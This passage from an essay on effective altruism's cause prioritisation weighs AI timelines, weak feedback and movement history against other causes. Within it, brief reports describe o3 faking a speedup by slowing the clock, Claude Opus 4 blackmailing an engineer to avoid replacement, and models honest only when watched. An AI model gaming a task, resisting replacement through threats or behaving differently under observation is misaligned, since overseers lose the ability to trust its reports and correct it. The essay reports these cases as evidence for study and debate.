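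The team therefore wanted donors to judge each project separately, asking what it needs in order to succeed, whether AI will help the other side as well, and how soon the benefits arrive. Timing matters most for a project like bed nets. One reader pointed out that nets last only about three years, so AI would have to arrive very soon to make them a bad purchase. To put numbers on this, suppose AI ends a problem at a constant rate of $h$ per year, and a project would otherwise spread its benefits evenly over $T$ years. The share of its value that remains is

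$$\frac{1-e^{-hT}}{hT}$$

If $h$ is 0.2, so that AI arrives in five years on average, a three-year project keeps 75% of its value and a 30-year project keeps 17%. AI's hundredfold lead would grow to 133-fold over the three-year project and about 600-fold over the 30-year one. A donor who expects AI soon therefore has much more reason to move away from slow projects than from bednets.

Another reader thought the team had answered the wrong argument. In this reader's view, people prioritise AI because it matters so much more than anything else, and whether it makes other work useless is a side issue. The team replied that it had deliberately not compared AI's importance with that of other causes. Its answer therefore shows that other causes keep much of their value, but not that any of them should rank higher.

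A third reader proposed a milder claim, that AI cuts the value of other causes by 50 to 90%. The team agreed that AI could greatly reduce the value of many projects but rejected a standard discount, because AI makes some projects more valuable. For example, lack of knowledge is currently the main barrier to making biological weapons. If AI supplies that knowledge, controls on the ingredients become much more important. Short timelines could therefore strengthen the case for biosecurity, AI's closest rival in the ranking, while weakening the case for global health.

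Short timelines could also make AI safety work less effective. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes the probability that AI arrives soon from how much good a strategy would do if it did. A five-year research programme does little good if dangerous systems arrive in two years. Some newer writing accepts that AI will transform everything but doesn't conclude that safety research comes first. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* asks people in every cause to plan for advanced AI, but says this doesn't mean everyone should work on AI safety. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues that people entering newer areas would generally do more good than additional people in technical safety or safety-related governance. 80,000 Hours names several such areas, including the moral status of digital minds.

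### Unproven causes and poor feedback

An older sceptical argument, which doesn't depend on any particular estimate, is that people are bad at guessing which attempts to do good will work and learn only when results prove them wrong. Programmes that sound sensible often fail. The Even Start programme in the United States taught parents and children to read together, but evaluators found no effect on literacy. GiveWell once estimated that VillageReach, its top charity at the time, saved a life for under $1,000, but later wasn't sure that the charity had made any difference. If estimates are this unreliable in fields with data, we should expect them to be worse for AI risk, where nobody can observe the result.

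If a donor divides an AI estimate by 10 to be careful, that safety margin may still be too small. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the ratings agency Moody's raised its default estimates for some top-rated securities by 50% as a precaution. Mortgage-backed securities then defaulted about 200 times as often as the agencies had predicted, largely because the agencies had treated defaults as more independent than they were.

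Taken literally, the argument would stop donors from funding almost any original research, since new research has no track record. Its proponents usually make an exception for projects whose main purpose is to learn something. Much AI safety work could qualify, but only if the results could show that the project failed.

technicalities called the lack of feedback probably the best objection within effective altruism, and chose to work on safety for machine learning systems partly for that reason. Progress in AI has since made this choice look better. A sceptic in the early 2010s could reasonably say that nobody had seen the problem, let alone a solution. Researchers can now study real systems that misbehave. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which OpenAI's model o3 had to speed up a program, but slowed the computer's clock instead so that the program only appeared faster. Over the same period,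 forecasts for general AI on the website Metaculus moved much closer, from a median of 50 years away in 2020 to about five. It is no longer reasonable to dismiss the danger as science fiction.

Evidence that AI is dangerous raises the estimate of $r$ in the earlier formula, but it isn't evidence that a particular project makes AI safer, so it has little effect on the estimate of $e$. Sometimes the same result raises $r$ and lowers $e$. In one of Anthropic's tests, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, learned that an engineer planned to replace it and blackmailed him in 90% of cases, even though Anthropic had already trained it extensively to be honest and harmless. This is a reason to worry more about AI and to expect less from that kind of training.

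Tests also give limited feedback, because a model that is honest only when it might get caught can score the same as one that is always honest. More capable models will be better at telling when someone is testing them. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it's much harder to know whether you're making progress on AI risk than on global health, pandemics or factory farming. Treating the causes equally doesn't remove this difference.

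### If the movement had a different history

freedomandutility (2022), in *EAs underestimate uncertainty in cause prioritisation*, asks readers to imagine 100 histories in which effective altruism emerged, and to guess how often it would have settled on the same priorities. An influential early member can make one cause bigger than it should be. About 69% of the movement's members lived in just five rich countries, and men and women in it ranked causes differently. A movement that began in India might have cared more about animals.

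The history of 80,000 Hours offers evidence both for and against the ranking's robustness. Its founders started with global poverty in 2009 and had moved to AI by 2016, so they didn't simply keep their first cause. But they learned about the importance of future generations from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and might not have done so in another city. According to Rethink Priorities, only 2% of the movement's prioritisation resources in 2025 went to comparing causes with one another, an imbalance it attributes partly to history. With so little comparison, a ranking that arose by accident could go uncorrected for a long time.

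Thomas Kwa, replying to freedomandutility, agreed that the movement would have missed AI risk in many of those histories, and thought this would have been a great loss. The movement could have been lucky to find the idea and still be right about it. Kwa also argued that critics need to show the direction of the bias. If possible bias were always a reason to be less confident than your model, you could apply the same rule to each less confident model until every cause looked equally good.

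freedomandutility wanted people to spread out over more causes, but several readers objected that uncertainty alone doesn't justify this. If everyone thinks cause Y is 99% likely to be the best, and then lowers that to 95%, each person should still choose Y. Karthik Tadepalli had a better argument for spreading out. Suppose the chance of being the best cause is 30% for AI, 20% each for biosecurity, animal welfare and global development, and 10% for something else. If each person simply picks the likeliest winner, they all work on AI. With logarithmic returns and equal stakes, another person in a cause with probability $p$ and a share $x$ of the workforce adds value in proportion to $p/x$. The best split makes this ratio equal everywhere, so 30% of people should work on AI, 20% on biosecurity and so on. AI would get the most people, but the next person should go to whichever cause is furthest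 below its share.

Since the movement settled on AI, many people outside it have come to share the concern, which makes it harder to explain the concern as an accident of who founded the movement. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though they didn't rank the three.
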